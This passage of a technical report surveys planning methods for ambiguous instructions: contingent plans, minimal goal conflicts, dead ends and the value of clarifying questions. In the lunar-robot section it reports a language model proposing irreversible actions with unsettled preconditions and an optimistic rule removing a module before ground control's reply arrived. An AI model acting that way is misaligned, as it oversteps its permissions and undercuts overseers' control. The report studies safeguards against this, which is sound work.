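R1 and R2 are compatible, since a state with one copy in the archive and none on the drive satisfies both. But if the archive is full and the agent cannot use it, no sequence of actions reaches that state. The agent can still achieve either goal alone, and it needs a planner to discover that it cannot achieve both.

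Checking the goals in pairs is not enough. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a truck with 13 units of fuel that can deliver any two of three packages but not all three. With 16 units it can deliver all three, so more resources remove the conflict here, unlike with R2 and R3.

Even when a joint plan exists, it can be a bad idea. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table "next Friday", and the agent cannot tell which of two Fridays this means. Booking a table on both days satisfies both readings, but it ties up a table that nobody will use and may cost the user a deposit.

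Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues set a cost limit, and an action sequence that exceeds it does not count as a plan. An outcome that only a wasteful sequence could achieve therefore becomes unreachable. R1 and R2 conflict under a limit of one action but not under a limit of two. Somebody has to choose the limit, and the user who typed the instruction probably never thought about one.

### Finding the smallest conflicts

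When no plan covers the whole candidate set, it helps to know which readings conflict. A minimal unsolvable goal subset is a set of goals that no single plan can achieve, although each smaller subset of it is achievable. In the truck example, this set contains all three deliveries, and in the project files example, it contains R2 and R3.

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues give two ways to find all minimal conflicts, which are unsolvable sets of goals that become solvable if any one goal is removed. Systematic weakening starts with the full set of goals and uses a planner to check whether it is achievable. If it is not, the search removes one goal at a time and checks each smaller set in the same way. Systematic strengthening starts with no goals and adds them one by one.

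Weakening needs four planner calls for the project files:

| Goals | Achievable together? |
|---|---|
| R1, R2, R3 | no |
| R1, R2 | yes: archive, delete |
| R1, R3 | yes: delete |
| R2, R3 | no |

R2 and R3 do not need to be tested individually, because each belongs to a pair already found to be achievable. So R2 and R3 together form the only minimal conflict.

In the worst case, the number of planner calls grows exponentially with the number of goals. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, avoid much of the repeated work by searching the state space only once. One of their methods stores all reachable states in a binary decision diagram and checks each set of goals against it. The other explores states one at a time and records the largest sets of goals found to hold together. For the project files, those sets are R1 with R2 and R1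 with R3. The minimal conflicts are then the smallest sets of goals contained in neither.

The second method, using a heuristic to skip states that could not add anything, found every minimal conflict in 745 of 1,517 test problems when the cost limit was three-quarters of the best known plan's cost. The best earlier method did so in 522. The test problems are standard planning benchmarks with many goals, so an instruction with a few readings should usually be much easier, as long as planning for each reading is not hard.

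These methods come from oversubscription planning, which deals with people who want more than any plan can deliver. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match conflict because both are in the evening. The parent can give up either one to make the rest possible, and the paper calls each such choice a minimal correction set. More generally, a minimal correction set includes at least one goal from every minimal conflict, and removing any goal from the set would leave some conflict without one.

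The parent wants both dinner and the match and has to sacrifice one, whereas the user with the project files has only one goal in mind and probably knows whether a copy should survive. The mathematics is the same, but in the user's case the agent needs information, which one answer can supply.

The agent can also use the minimal conflict to decide what to ask. It needs to know whether the user wants to keep a copy, but not whether the user is short of storage, because R1 is not in the conflict. If the user wants a copy, "archive, delete" covers R1 and R2. If the user wants every copy gone, "delete" covers R1 and R3. If the user has no view either way, both plans will do. An answer is informative enough if the readings it leaves open contain no complete minimal conflict, even if the agent never learns which of those readings was right. In a three-way conflict like the truck's, ruling out any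 one of the three readings is enough.

In *RADAR-X* (2020), an interactive planning interface, a user proposes some actions, and the system looks for combinations that cannot appear in the same plan and asks the user to drop something from each. This helps reveal the user's preferences, but the number of combinations grows rapidly as the user proposes more actions.

Long lists of conflicts may also be more than people can use. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives a small delivery example in which 11 wishes produce 10 minimal conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family afternoon with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. Each goal was worth a set number of points, and participants could ask about conflicts by picking standard questions or by talking to a language model. Only 19 participants found the best combination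 of goals, and average scores were almost the same with the two interfaces. Three readings can produce at most three minimal conflicts, which is one reason to keep the candidate set small.

### When meeting every goal is not enough

The proof is about goal formulas, but people also care about things their instructions leave out. Weld and Etzioni describe a construction robot told to fill a pothole. It fills the hole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. The result satisfies the goal formula, but nobody would find it acceptable.

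A partial remedy is to specify more in each reading of the objective. The formulation in *Goal Alignment* can include the absence of an unwanted side effect as one of the goal's facts. This covers damage that remains when the plan ends, such as the oil slick, but not side effects that occur along the way and leave no trace.

That requires a reading to include conditions on the whole course of the plan. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example "never bring kids shopping", which their system would turn into a formula that must hold in every state the plan passes through. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues show how to compile such formulas into ordinary goal facts by adding a record to the state of whether the plan has complied so far. Because this record is part of the state, the conjunction result applies to these readings as well.

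This protects users only if their real goal is in the candidate set. Imagine a user who needs space on the drive and has promised a client never to copy the files anywhere else. "Delete" would suit this user, but "Archive, delete" would break the promise, even though it meets R1. The user's real goal is a fourth reading, which is missing from the candidate set.

Joint plans are especially prone to this problem because they include steps that some readings of the objective do not call for, and each extra step could do something the user would have ruled out if asked. The planner's model can also have gaps. The position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) discusses harmful side effects of plans made for underspecified goals and argues that planning with learned models may add to the risk.

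Two readings that a single plan can satisfy can still conflict if the plan must also be as short as possible under each. The only shortest plan for R1 is "delete", and the only shortest plan for R2 is "unpublish", so no plan meets this requirement for both. If each user accepts up to twice the minimum number of actions, "archive, delete" is acceptable to both.

A joint plan therefore works only if people are somewhat flexible about what they will accept. If each reading has its own cost limit, the joint plan must stay within the lowest one.

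Weld and Etzioni also prefer thresholds, for computational reasons. Their agent accepts any plan that achieves the goal and obeys the rules, whereas an agent searching for the best plan may in the worst case have to examine every plan. But with thresholds, a user with a clear goal can get a plan that is noticeably worse than the obvious one. A conjunction of thresholds doesn't specify how much worse is tolerable, or how to compromise when no plan meets them all.

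Prohibitions combine more easily than requirements. Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" constraints forbid the agent to make a condition false if it was true at the start. Any set of these constraints is consistent. Even protecting both *P* and not *P* just means the agent must leave *P* unchanged. So every conflict between readings involves at least one reading that requires a change.

Prohibitions can still make a joint plan impossible. The plan has to obey the prohibitions in every reading, and one reading may prohibit a step that another requires. If R1 prohibited new copies, it would rule out archiving, and no plan would then cover both R1 and R2.

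### Is doing nothing acceptable?

In the construction above, the empty plan, in which the agent does nothing, must meet the same test as any other plan. If the agent knows the starting state, the empty plan is conformant exactly when that state already satisfies every reading of the instruction. Inaction breaks none of Weld and Etzioni's prohibitions, so it can look safe when the instruction is unclear, even if it isn't conformant.

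For most instructions, doing nothing satisfies none of the candidate readings, because people usually ask for something when they want a change. The project files start out on the drive and open to outsiders, so inaction fails under R1, R2 and R3. Instructions to preserve something, such as "keep these files safe", are an exception. The agent may also suspect that the user was only thinking aloud. Doing nothing is right under that reading, but adding that reading to the candidate set does not make inaction acceptable under the others.

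Inaction is a better default when the user is also doing the job. Fern and colleagues let their assistant pass on any turn. In a restricted version of their model, the user accepts help if it is useful and otherwise carries on without losing anything, so an assistant that passes leaves the user no worse off than having no assistant. If the user has delegated the whole job, an assistant that passes stalls it, at least until somebody notices.

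Weld and Etzioni argue that an agent should refuse an order to free disk space if the only way to comply is to delete valuable files that it is forbidden to delete. They also warn that inaction can be as dangerous as action. Under R2, strangers can keep reading the project files while the agent waits. But as long as the files stay where they are, the agent can still satisfy whichever reading turns out to be right. Deleting the only copy would make R2 permanently impossible to satisfy.

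## Building plans that branch on what is learned

No fixed sequence of actions satisfies all three readings of "get rid of the old project files", because R2 requires a surviving copy and R3 forbids one. An agent that can ask the user a question can instead prepare a different continuation for each answer.

### What counts as a solution

*Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Blumenthal and Shani, 2023) defines a contingent planning problem as having five parts: a set of facts, a set of acting actions, a set of sensing actions, a formula describing the possible starting states, and a goal. Each sensing action *a* reveals the truth values of a set of facts, obs(*a*).

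The solution is a contingent plan, a tree that branches on observations and reaches the goal at every leaf. A conformant plan is such a tree with a single leaf. If actions have predictable results, each starting state leads down exactly one path, so a contingent plan never needs more leaves than there are starting states.

Brafman and Shani give the example of a patient who has exactly one of *n* diseases. Each disease has its own test and its own treatment, and the agent may give a treatment only when it knows the patient has the disease it treats, because the wrong treatment does further damage. With two or more diseases, no fixed sequence of actions works. A branching plan runs the first test, looks at the result, treats the first disease if the result is positive and otherwise moves on to the second test. After *n* − 1 negative results only one disease is left, so the agent can skip the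 last test. The tree has *n* leaves, and its longest path has *n* − 1 tests, *n* − 1 looks at a result and one treatment, for a total of 2*n* − 1 actions.

An ambiguous instruction has the same structure, with readings in place of diseases and questions in place of tests. In the previous section's construction, the hidden facts *i*₁, *i*₂ and *i*₃ record which reading the user meant. "Ask" is a sensing action with no preconditions and obs(ask) = {*i*₁, *i*₂, *i*₃}. After the answer, the agent keeps only the readings that fit it. This assumes that the user knows the answer and gives it truthfully, and that the agent understands it.

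Questions also change what a plan has to achieve. When the agent could not ask any, every outcome had to meet the goals of all the readings, because the agent's actions could not depend on the hidden facts. If the agent can ask questions and the state of the files is known, a tree is a solution exactly when the outcome at each leaf meets the goals of all the readings consistent with the answers on the path to that leaf. For example, a leaf reached only after the answer "keep a copy" does not have to satisfy R3.

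### Choosing actions and preparing for every answer

The agent chooses its actions but not its observations, so its plan needs only one good action in each belief state, and a continuation for every observation that might follow that action. Computer scientists call a search with this structure AND-OR search, because any one good action is enough (OR) but the plan must handle all the possible observations (AND).

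Bonet and Geffner (2000), in *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space*, express the worst-case cost of the best plan from a belief state *b* as

*V*(*b*) = minₐ [ *c*(*a*) + maxₒ *V*(*b*ₐ,ₒ) ].

Here *c*(*a*) is the cost of action *a*, and *b*ₐ,ₒ is the belief state after the agent takes *a* and observes *o*. If *b* contains only goal states, *V*(*b*) is 0. The minimum corresponds to the "or" and the maximum to the "and". If any possible observation after an action has no successful continuation, the maximum is infinite and the action is useless, however well it does after other observations.

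In the project-files example, a belief state consists of the known state of the files and the candidate set. Suppose that every action costs 1, including the question. The equation then gives these values for the five possible first actions:

| First action | Best continuation | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|
| ask | delete under R1 or R3, unpublish under R2 | 2 |
| unpublish | ask, then delete under R1 or R3 | 3 |
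| shred (no effect yet) | ask, then one action as in the first row | 3 |
| archive | delete, ask, then shred under R3 | 4 |
| delete | none that works under R2 | infinite |

The best plan is to ask and then take one action. The plan that starts by archiving takes three actions under R1 or R2 and four under R3, but it satisfies R1 and R2 before the agent asks anything, which matters if the user is slow to answer.

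The best question depends on both the candidate set and what the agent has already done. An agent that asks first only has to find out whether the user needs a copy kept, while one that has already archived and deleted only has to find out whether the user meant R3, which it can do by asking "Must every copy go?"

The plan in the last row of the table, "Delete, ask", leads to a dead end if the user meant R2. It uses the same two actions as the R1 branch of the best plan, but in the opposite order, so the only copy is gone before the user can answer.

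Larger problems need a more selective search. AO*, the standard algorithm for AND-OR graphs, requires a graph without loops, and belief states often form loops. Here, archiving and then shredding takes the agent back to where it started. Bonet and Geffner instead use real-time dynamic programming, which simulates many runs. At each belief state, the simulated agent takes the action with the least estimated effort, then corrects the estimate for that belief state. Without these corrections, the agent could circle forever, but with them, going round a loop raises the estimates along it until another action looks better.

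The search also needs initial estimates. One that Bonet and Geffner use assumes that the agent can see everything, and takes its value from the worst state in the belief state. For the project files this gives 1, because one action is enough under each reading if the agent knows which reading is right. The true value is 2, because the agent must also ask a question to find out. Blumenthal and Shani see this as a weakness of any estimate based on one state at a time, since no single state shows what the agent has yet to find out. For one of their own estimates, they apply actions to several states together and use sensing actions to eliminate the states that do not fit the observations.

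### Plans with only a few branch points

Deciding whether a contingent plan exists is 2-EXP-complete, which makes it harder than the conformant problem. A plan that exists may be too big to write down, or too big for people to check. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2003) describes these difficulties in the daily plans for a Mars rover. Scientists and operators have to understand and edit each plan, engineers have to simulate it in detail in limited time, and the rover has little bandwidth and storage. Meuleau and Smith therefore look for the best plan with at most *k* branch points. The plan is conformant when *k* = 0 and can branch on everything when *k* is unlimited.

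Meuleau and Smith's method labels each state with the number of branch points that the plan has left. An "observe-and-branch" action takes no time, returns an observation and lowers that number by one. All other actions return nothing. Once the number reaches zero, the rest of the plan is a fixed sequence. The planner solves the problem for zero branch points, uses the result to solve it for one, and so on up to *k*. If the best plan never uses observe-and-branch, some fixed sequence is at least as good as any branching plan the method considers. The method uses probabilities and maximises expected reward, so its plans are not guaranteed to succeed in every case.

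A planner cannot build such a plan by combining the best actions for each state. The best action is to delete under R1 and to unpublish under R2, but an agent that cannot tell R1 from R2 and may not ask should archive and then delete. Meuleau and Smith compute values for belief states, so the planner can choose an action when several states remain possible.

Meuleau and Smith consider several ways to count branch points. A general limit applies to the whole tree, a linear plan has one main line whose side branches do not branch again, and a balanced limit applies separately to each path from the root to a leaf. They call the balanced version "a bit contrived", but it suits questions well because the user follows only one path, so a balanced limit of *k* means that no user has to answer more than *k* questions. A limit of one is enough for the project files, though it does not determine whether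 that question is worth the user's time.

### Guessing, acting and replanning

An agent can avoid building the whole tree by working out its next few actions and thinking again when it learns something. Brafman and Shani's planner, SDR, does this in a loop:

1. It picks one state from the current belief state and assumes that this is the true one.
2. It asks a classical planner for an action sequence that would work if the assumption were right. The sequence has to end with the agent knowing that it has reached the goal, so it usually includes sensing actions.
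3. It carries out the sequence until an observation contradicts the assumption.
4. It removes every state that does not fit the observation, and starts again.

The assumption is usually wrong, but this need not be harmful, because each time an observation contradicts it, the agent can rule out at least the state it assumed.

In *K-planner*, a 2011 system that Bonet and Geffner describe in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*, the classical planner chooses the assumptions itself. The system turns each sensor into two imaginary actions, one that makes a fact known to be true and one that makes it known to be false, and the planner uses whichever makes the goal easier to reach. If the agent is looking for an object, for instance, the plan may assume that the object is at the nearest location. The agent follows the plan only until a real sensor can check the assumption,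 which here means walking to that location and looking.

K-planner can handle problems whose full trees would be too large to build. In one test, an agent had to find and deliver 18 balls of four possible colours on a 9-by-9 grid, which allows more than 10⁴⁵ starting states. K-planner solved 462 of 545 test problems from six families, with a limit of 30 minutes each. It solved all 100 problems in the two families about a monster called the Wumpus, but only 26 of the 75 about coloured balls. The failures were partly due to the implementation, which read in and prepared the whole problem again every time it replanned.

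Brafman and Shani prove that an idealised version of SDR, which tracks every possible state, reaches the goal in finitely many steps if the problem is "belief-connected". A problem is belief-connected if, whatever the agent has done so far and whichever remaining state is the true one, some sequence of actions still lets the agent reach the goal and know it has done so. The number of planning rounds is then at most the number of starting states, so three readings need at most three rounds. K-planner has a similar guarantee if the state space is connected and there are some restrictions on how hidden facts can affect the results of actions.

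### How a dead end breaks the guarantee

The project-files problem is not belief-connected, because the agent can delete the only copy while R2 is still possible. Suppose SDR assumes R1. "Ask, delete" solves the resulting classical problem, because under that assumption the answer will be "R1", which rules out the other readings. But "delete, ask" also solves it and is just as short, so a classical planner could return either. If it returns "delete, ask" and the user meant R2, the agent learns this only after it has deleted the only copy.

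So checking at the end that the agent has satisfied the right reading is not enough. SDR requires that check, and the plan "delete, ask" still passes it in the case that the planner assumed. Bonet and Geffner acknowledge that K-planner has the same limitation, because planning on optimistic assumptions can be a bad idea when the agent cannot undo its actions.

An agent can also get stuck without destroying anything. Suppose a fact *p* is unknown and unobservable, an action flips it between true and false, and the goal is for *p* to be true. The agent is never more than one flip from the goal, but it can never know that it has got there. Brafman and Shani, who give this example, call it a belief dead end. The project files without the "ask" action are another case, because one action satisfies whichever reading is right, but no sequence of actions lets the agent be sure it has done so.

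An undo function would remove many dead ends, but it cannot completely remove this one. R3 requires that no copy survive, and a copy the agent could restore would be a surviving copy. Any agent that can carry out R3 must therefore have some action that makes R2 impossible.

A stricter precondition works better. Brafman and Shani's main version of the Wumpus problem lets the agent enter a square only if it knows that the square is safe, so it can never walk into the monster. Similarly, a designer could forbid the agent from removing the last copy of the files unless it knows that the user did not mean R2. "Delete, ask" would then be invalid, but "ask, then one action" and "archive, delete, ask, shred if R3" would still be allowed. If the user always answers, the problem becomes belief-connected and the guarantee applies again.

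Better preconditions cannot help when every plan risks failure. Shtutland, Shmaryahu and colleagues (2023), in *Unavoidable deadends in deterministic partially observable contingent planning*, argue that many real problems have plans that reach the goal from some starting states but none that reaches it from all. The agent in the project-files example, however, can avoid the dead end by asking before it deletes.

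### A bartender that takes orders

A robot bartender with two industrial arms and an animatronic talking head was one of the early systems to plan its questions in this way. In *Planning for Social Interaction in a Robot Bartender Domain*, Petrick and Foster (2013) used a general-purpose planner called PKS to control both what the robot said and what it did, whereas dialogue systems of the time usually relied on special-purpose tools.

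The robot bartender knows that a customer wants a drink but not which one. "Ask-drink" is a sensing action that returns the customer's request, and "serve" requires the robot to know that request. If the bar offers juice, water and beer, PKS produces a plan in which the robot greets the customer, asks for the order and acknowledges it. The plan then splits into three branches, one for each drink, and each branch ends with a goodbye.

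PKS can also produce a plan without branches. If it has no list of drinks, it treats the customer's request as a variable whose value will be available by the time the robot needs it. The plan includes the step "serve whatever the customer asked for". This works because every order calls for the same kind of action. A plan for the project files needs branches because deleting and unpublishing are different actions.

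Conversations often depart from the plan, so the robot compares what happens with what it expected and replans if they differ. If it fails to understand a customer, it tells the customer so and asks again. If the customer orders in reply to the greeting, the new plan leaves out the question. Petrick and Foster tested the system with 31 people. About 95 per cent of customers managed to order a drink, and planning usually took less than a tenth of a second. The robot needed between 3 and 22 turns, with a mean of 5.8, and most orders included at least one remark that the speech recogniser processed with low confidence.

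The robot acted on the recogniser's best guess and discarded the others, so it could serve the wrong drink when the recogniser was confident but wrong. Petrick and Foster proposed keeping enough of the most likely interpretations for their combined probability to pass a threshold, and telling the planner that exactly one of them was right. The planner could then add a question to distinguish between them, which customers would probably prefer to being told to repeat themselves. Those interpretations would be what this report calls a candidate set.

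Unreliable answers are harder to fit into a contingent plan. Blumenthal and Shani model a noisy sensor as an indicator light that the agent sees perfectly but that is only loosely connected to the fact of interest. Similarly, an agent may hear the user's words exactly, but those words are only uncertain evidence of which reading the user meant. If a user could give any answer under any reading, no answer rules out a reading. A planner that tracks only the set of possible readings then learns nothing from asking, so the agent needs probabilities to use the answer.

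### A repair robot that waits for permission

A wrong drink does little harm, but a robot on the Moon can do damage that nobody is there to repair. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, published in November 2026, concerns a robot that looks after a base near the lunar south pole. In its main example, a power unit has failed because of a faulty module, and the spare listed in the inventory turns out to be unusable. The only working modules are in units that are switched on. Removing one permanently damages the connector, so the robot needs approval from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

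The paper identifies four assumptions of textbook contingent planning that fail in this setting:

- **The description of the possible starting states is correct.** Inventory records drift away from what is really on the shelves.
- **Actions have predictable results.** The robot can fail to grasp an object, and a reset may not work.
- **Sensing takes no time and is always available.** Reading a serial plate takes seconds, a request to Earth takes minutes, and there is a latest moment to send one.
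- **There are no dead ends.** The robot cannot mend a damaged connector.

The last assumption applies more to the guarantees for online replanning than to contingent planning as a whole. A planner that builds the full tree can handle dead ends, as the project-files example shows. The other three assumptions also affect the full tree, and each has a counterpart in dealing with users. For example, an agent's notes about a user may be out of date, and the user may go home before the agent asks.

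The proposed method, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), lets a language model suggest the plan but checks each action against what the robot knows. The robot may take a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false. It may take an irreversible action only if it knows that all the preconditions are true. If it doesn't know whether they are true, it looks for the set of sensing actions that would find out in time using the fewest resources. If no such set exists, or if Earth refuses, the robot stops.

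Approval from Earth is a hidden fact that stays the same throughout the mission. It is a precondition for removing the module, and only a request to Earth can reveal it. The facts *i*₁, *i*₂ and *i*₃ work the same way, with the user in place of ground control.

The researchers compared AKR with two simpler rules, one cautious and the other optimistic about every action. In a detailed simulation of the rover, all three used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In a larger set of simplified trials, all three used a conventional search planner. A hazardous action is an irreversible one that the robot takes when a precondition is false.

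| Rule | Simplified trials with a hazardous action | Successes in 27 detailed runs | Median time, relative to the fastest run on the same mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious about everything | none | 25 | 1.50 |
| optimistic about everything | about 7% | 24 | 1.13 |
| AKR | none | 25 | 1.10 |

The figures in the first column come from 21,000 trials per rule in which all observations were accurate. AKR's record in these trials follows from a proof that a robot with accurate measurements never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever plan it receives. The detailed runs show that the check was needed. The language model proposed an irreversible action with an unsettled precondition 19 times in AKR's 58 runs, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. AKR blocked all 23. Under the optimistic rule, the robot went ahead in all 21 comparable cases, and 8 of those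 actions were hazardous.

The rules differed most in whether the robot waited for permission. In 28,000 simplified trials per rule, ground control refused half of all requests at random. The AKR robot always waited, while the optimistic robot removed the module before the reply arrived in all but one trial. In about half of those trials, ground control would have refused.

Being cautious about everything was just as safe, but it was slower and sometimes left the robot stuck. For instance, the robot needs an empty gripper to read a serial plate. If it is holding something and does not know whether any shelf is free, the cautious rule forbids it to put the object down, so it can never empty its gripper to read the plate. AKR lets it try a shelf, because a failed attempt only wastes time.

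All of this evidence comes from simulation, and the mission times exclude the language model's thinking time, a median of 744 seconds per AKR run. The proof also depends on accurate measurements, but about 0.7 per cent of the values sensed in the detailed runs were wrong. In the simplified trials, AKR took no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2 per cent, and took them in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5 per cent.

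AKR also protects only what a designer has written into the preconditions. The lunar robot waits for Earth's approval because its designers made that approval a precondition for removing the module. In the table of file actions, "delete" has no preconditions, so AKR would let the agent delete the only copy without asking. The agent would hold back only if a designer had foreseen that some users want a copy kept and had added the precondition that this user does not want one.

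## When a question is worth asking

An agent that checks with the user before every doubtful step will rarely do harm, but it is tiresome to use. A contingent planner has no reason to limit its questions if they carry no penalty, and one that plans for the worst case will ask even when that case is very unlikely. An agent can ask less if it can estimate roughly how likely each interpretation of the objective is and how much a mistake would matter.

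### What an answer is worth

The value of a question is the expected gain from choosing a plan after the answer instead of before it, minus the cost of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a formula of this kind. Let *p* be the agent's probabilities for the readings, and let *V*(*p*) be the expected worth of the best plan under those probabilities. The value of question *q* is then

E[*V*(*p* | *y*)] − *V*(*p*) − *c*(*q*),

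where *c*(*q*) is the cost of asking and the average E runs over the possible answers *y*.

In the project files example, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to R1 (free the drive), 0.3 to R2 (end outside access but keep a copy) and 0.2 to R3 (destroy every copy). An acceptable result is worth 10, an unacceptable result that the user can still fix is worth 0, and destroying a copy that the user needed is worth −30.

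| Plan | R1 | R2 | R3 | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 10 | −30 | 10 | −2 |
| unpublish | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| archive, delete | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Without asking, the agent should archive and delete, which is worth 8. If it first asks "Do you need to keep a copy?", it can archive and delete after a "yes" and only delete after a "no". Both results are worth 10, so asking adds 2, and the question is worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than 2.

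The next table compares three questions, each of which gets a "yes" under only one reading. The gains leave out the cost of asking.

| Question | "Yes" under | Information in the answer | Gain | Gain if the archive is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you need to keep a copy? | R2 | 0.88 bits | 2 | 7 |
| Must every copy go? | R3 | 0.72 bits | 2 | 2 |
| Are you short of storage? | R1 | 1.00 bit | 0 | 5 |

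The storage question splits the probability exactly in half, so the agent learns as much from the answer as it can from any yes-or-no question. The agent still gains nothing by asking while the archive has room, because "archive, delete" is as good as any other plan whichever answer it gets.

In general, if one plan is best after every possible answer, its average worth over the answers equals its expected worth before the question, so asking gains nothing and the agent loses the cost of asking. For example, an agent that has ruled out R2 should delete the files without asking whether the user meant R1 or R3.

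When the archive is full, "archive, delete" is no longer possible, and the best plan without a question is worth only 3. Two of the three questions then become much more valuable. A plan that covers most of the probable readings therefore partly substitutes for asking. A question is useless if no action can satisfy any of the readings. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) makes this point about infeasible requests.

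Many systems nevertheless pick the question that reduces their uncertainty most. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ignores both the burden of asking and the question's effect on the result. The paper's assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might mean, simulates the answer to each candidate question and estimates how good its next action would then be. It asks only if it estimates that asking would be better than acting immediately. On a household planning benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the simulated users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked.

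REVOIR often skips the question when users can easily correct a result after seeing it. This makes sense for a wrong answer to a factual query, but a correction can't help once the agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

A common alternative is to keep asking until the agent's confidence passes a threshold, which someone has to tune for each task. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared this with weighing the gain from a question against the user's effort in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Weighing the gain against effort did at least as well as the best hand-tuned thresholds. Its advantage was largest, up to 1.36 points of utility, when questions demanded a lot of effort from the user.

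### Asking what the agent may change

All of these calculations need probabilities. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a method for choosing questions without them. The user has stated a goal but not which side effects are acceptable. The agent sorts the features of the world, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open, into those it may change, those it must leave alone and those it is unsure about. It leaves the unsure features alone until the user permits a change. With *n* such features, there are 2ⁿ possible readings of what the user would allow. A plan that changes none of these features is acceptable under every reading, but it may be slow.

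In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The other good routes all go through a closed door, and two of them also require moving a box. The robot could also ask about another door and another box, but no best route involves either, so those questions would have no value.

The agent plans repeatedly to find the features worth asking about. It first plans as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature, and notes that the best route dirties the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet off limits, and notes that the new best route changes the door and one of the boxes. It keeps planning with different combinations of the noted features off limits until it finds no new ones. In the example, it finds four features, and a pruning rule lets it skip 11 of their 16 combinations.

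The user will answer one question about at most *k* features. The agent picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose compared with asking the best other question of the same size. Suppose *k* is 1 and the robot already has a safe but slow route. Crossing the carpet would save five minutes, and using the door would save three. If the robot asks about the carpet, it could lose three minutes, because the user might have allowed only the door. If it asks about the door, it could lose five, so it asks about the carpet.

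That choice doesn't depend on how likely the user is to agree. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the user allows the carpet and a 50 per cent chance for the door, asking about the carpet saves half a minute on average and asking about the door saves a minute and a half. Minimising regret is a sensible rule when the agent has no trustworthy probabilities, but when it has them, the rule can lead it to ask the less useful question.

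Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets placed at random, over 1,500 trials. The method always found a question with the lowest possible worst-case regret, using much less computation than an exhaustive search. A greedy method that builds the question step by step was often just as good when the question could cover only a few features. When the question could cover nearly all of them, even random choices did well. The new method had its biggest advantage when it had to choose four of ten relevant features. It also beat the greedy method on average regret when the simulated user's answers were random, except when the user was almost certain to grant or refuse permission.

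A badly chosen question cannot make this agent unsafe, because the agent keeps its original safe plan unless the user permits a better one. This assumes that the user answers correctly and understands the features the same way the agent does.

The method also assumes that the agent already has a safe plan. For agents without one, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for the fewest questions that will either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. In a small example, one route changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. The chance that changing a feature is allowed is 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.6 for each of the others.

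Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" makes further questions unnecessary. Starting with feature 2 or 3 takes 2.24, even though the user is more likely to say yes to those. The paper's two quick methods for choosing questions came close to the optimum on grids with up to 14 carpets. With 14 carpets, computing the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question.

An agent that can ask repeatedly also needs to know when to stop. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses regret for this too: the agent stops asking once the worst-case regret of its best plan is acceptably low.

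### Asking the user or checking the world

Users cannot supply all the information an agent is missing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, examined 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks and found that 89.1 per cent of the missing information concerned the world, such as the state of a booking, and 10.9 per cent concerned what the user wanted.

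The PROUR system samples five interpretations of the user's goal and estimates the probabilities of the next action under each. If the interpretations point to different actions, PROUR asks the user. If they agree but each leaves the next action uncertain, it checks the world using tools that change nothing. For example, all the uncertainty is about the user if there are two interpretations and each calls for a different action, but it is all about the world if both give the same 50–50 split between actions.

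The comparison covered 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with the small language model Qwen3-8B as the agent. One rival method, from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), trains a model to ask the question that makes the user's goal easiest to identify. The counts in the table include only questions and checks that took a separate turn.

| Method | Success rate | Questions per task | Checks per task |
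|---|---|---|---|
| agent alone | 17.4% | not counted | not counted |
| information-gain questions | 22.9% | 2.7 | none |
| Ask-before-Plan, the best earlier method | 23.6% | 2.4 | none |
| PROUR, questions only | 25.2% | 2.0 | none |
| PROUR, checks only | 22.9% | none | 8.5 |
| PROUR | 28.2% | 2.2 | 4.8 |

PROUR raised the success rate of a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 37.1 to 48.2 per cent, asking 2.6 questions per task. The advantage of combining questions and checks was less clear on the airline tasks, where checks alone did slightly better than the full system.

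PROUR asks only when the interpretations imply different next actions, so it avoids some worthless questions. But it uses the same threshold whether the next action is a harmless lookup or an irreversible deletion. A rule based on the value of a question would treat those two cases very differently.

The household agent in *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind its options, such as "the cupcake is in the living room". It scores each option by how likely its assumptions are, how much it would help and how much effort it would take. It scores messaging a partner in the same way as walking over to look. The agent did better than ones that relied on frequent messages, and people in a user study found its communication more efficient and more trustworthy.

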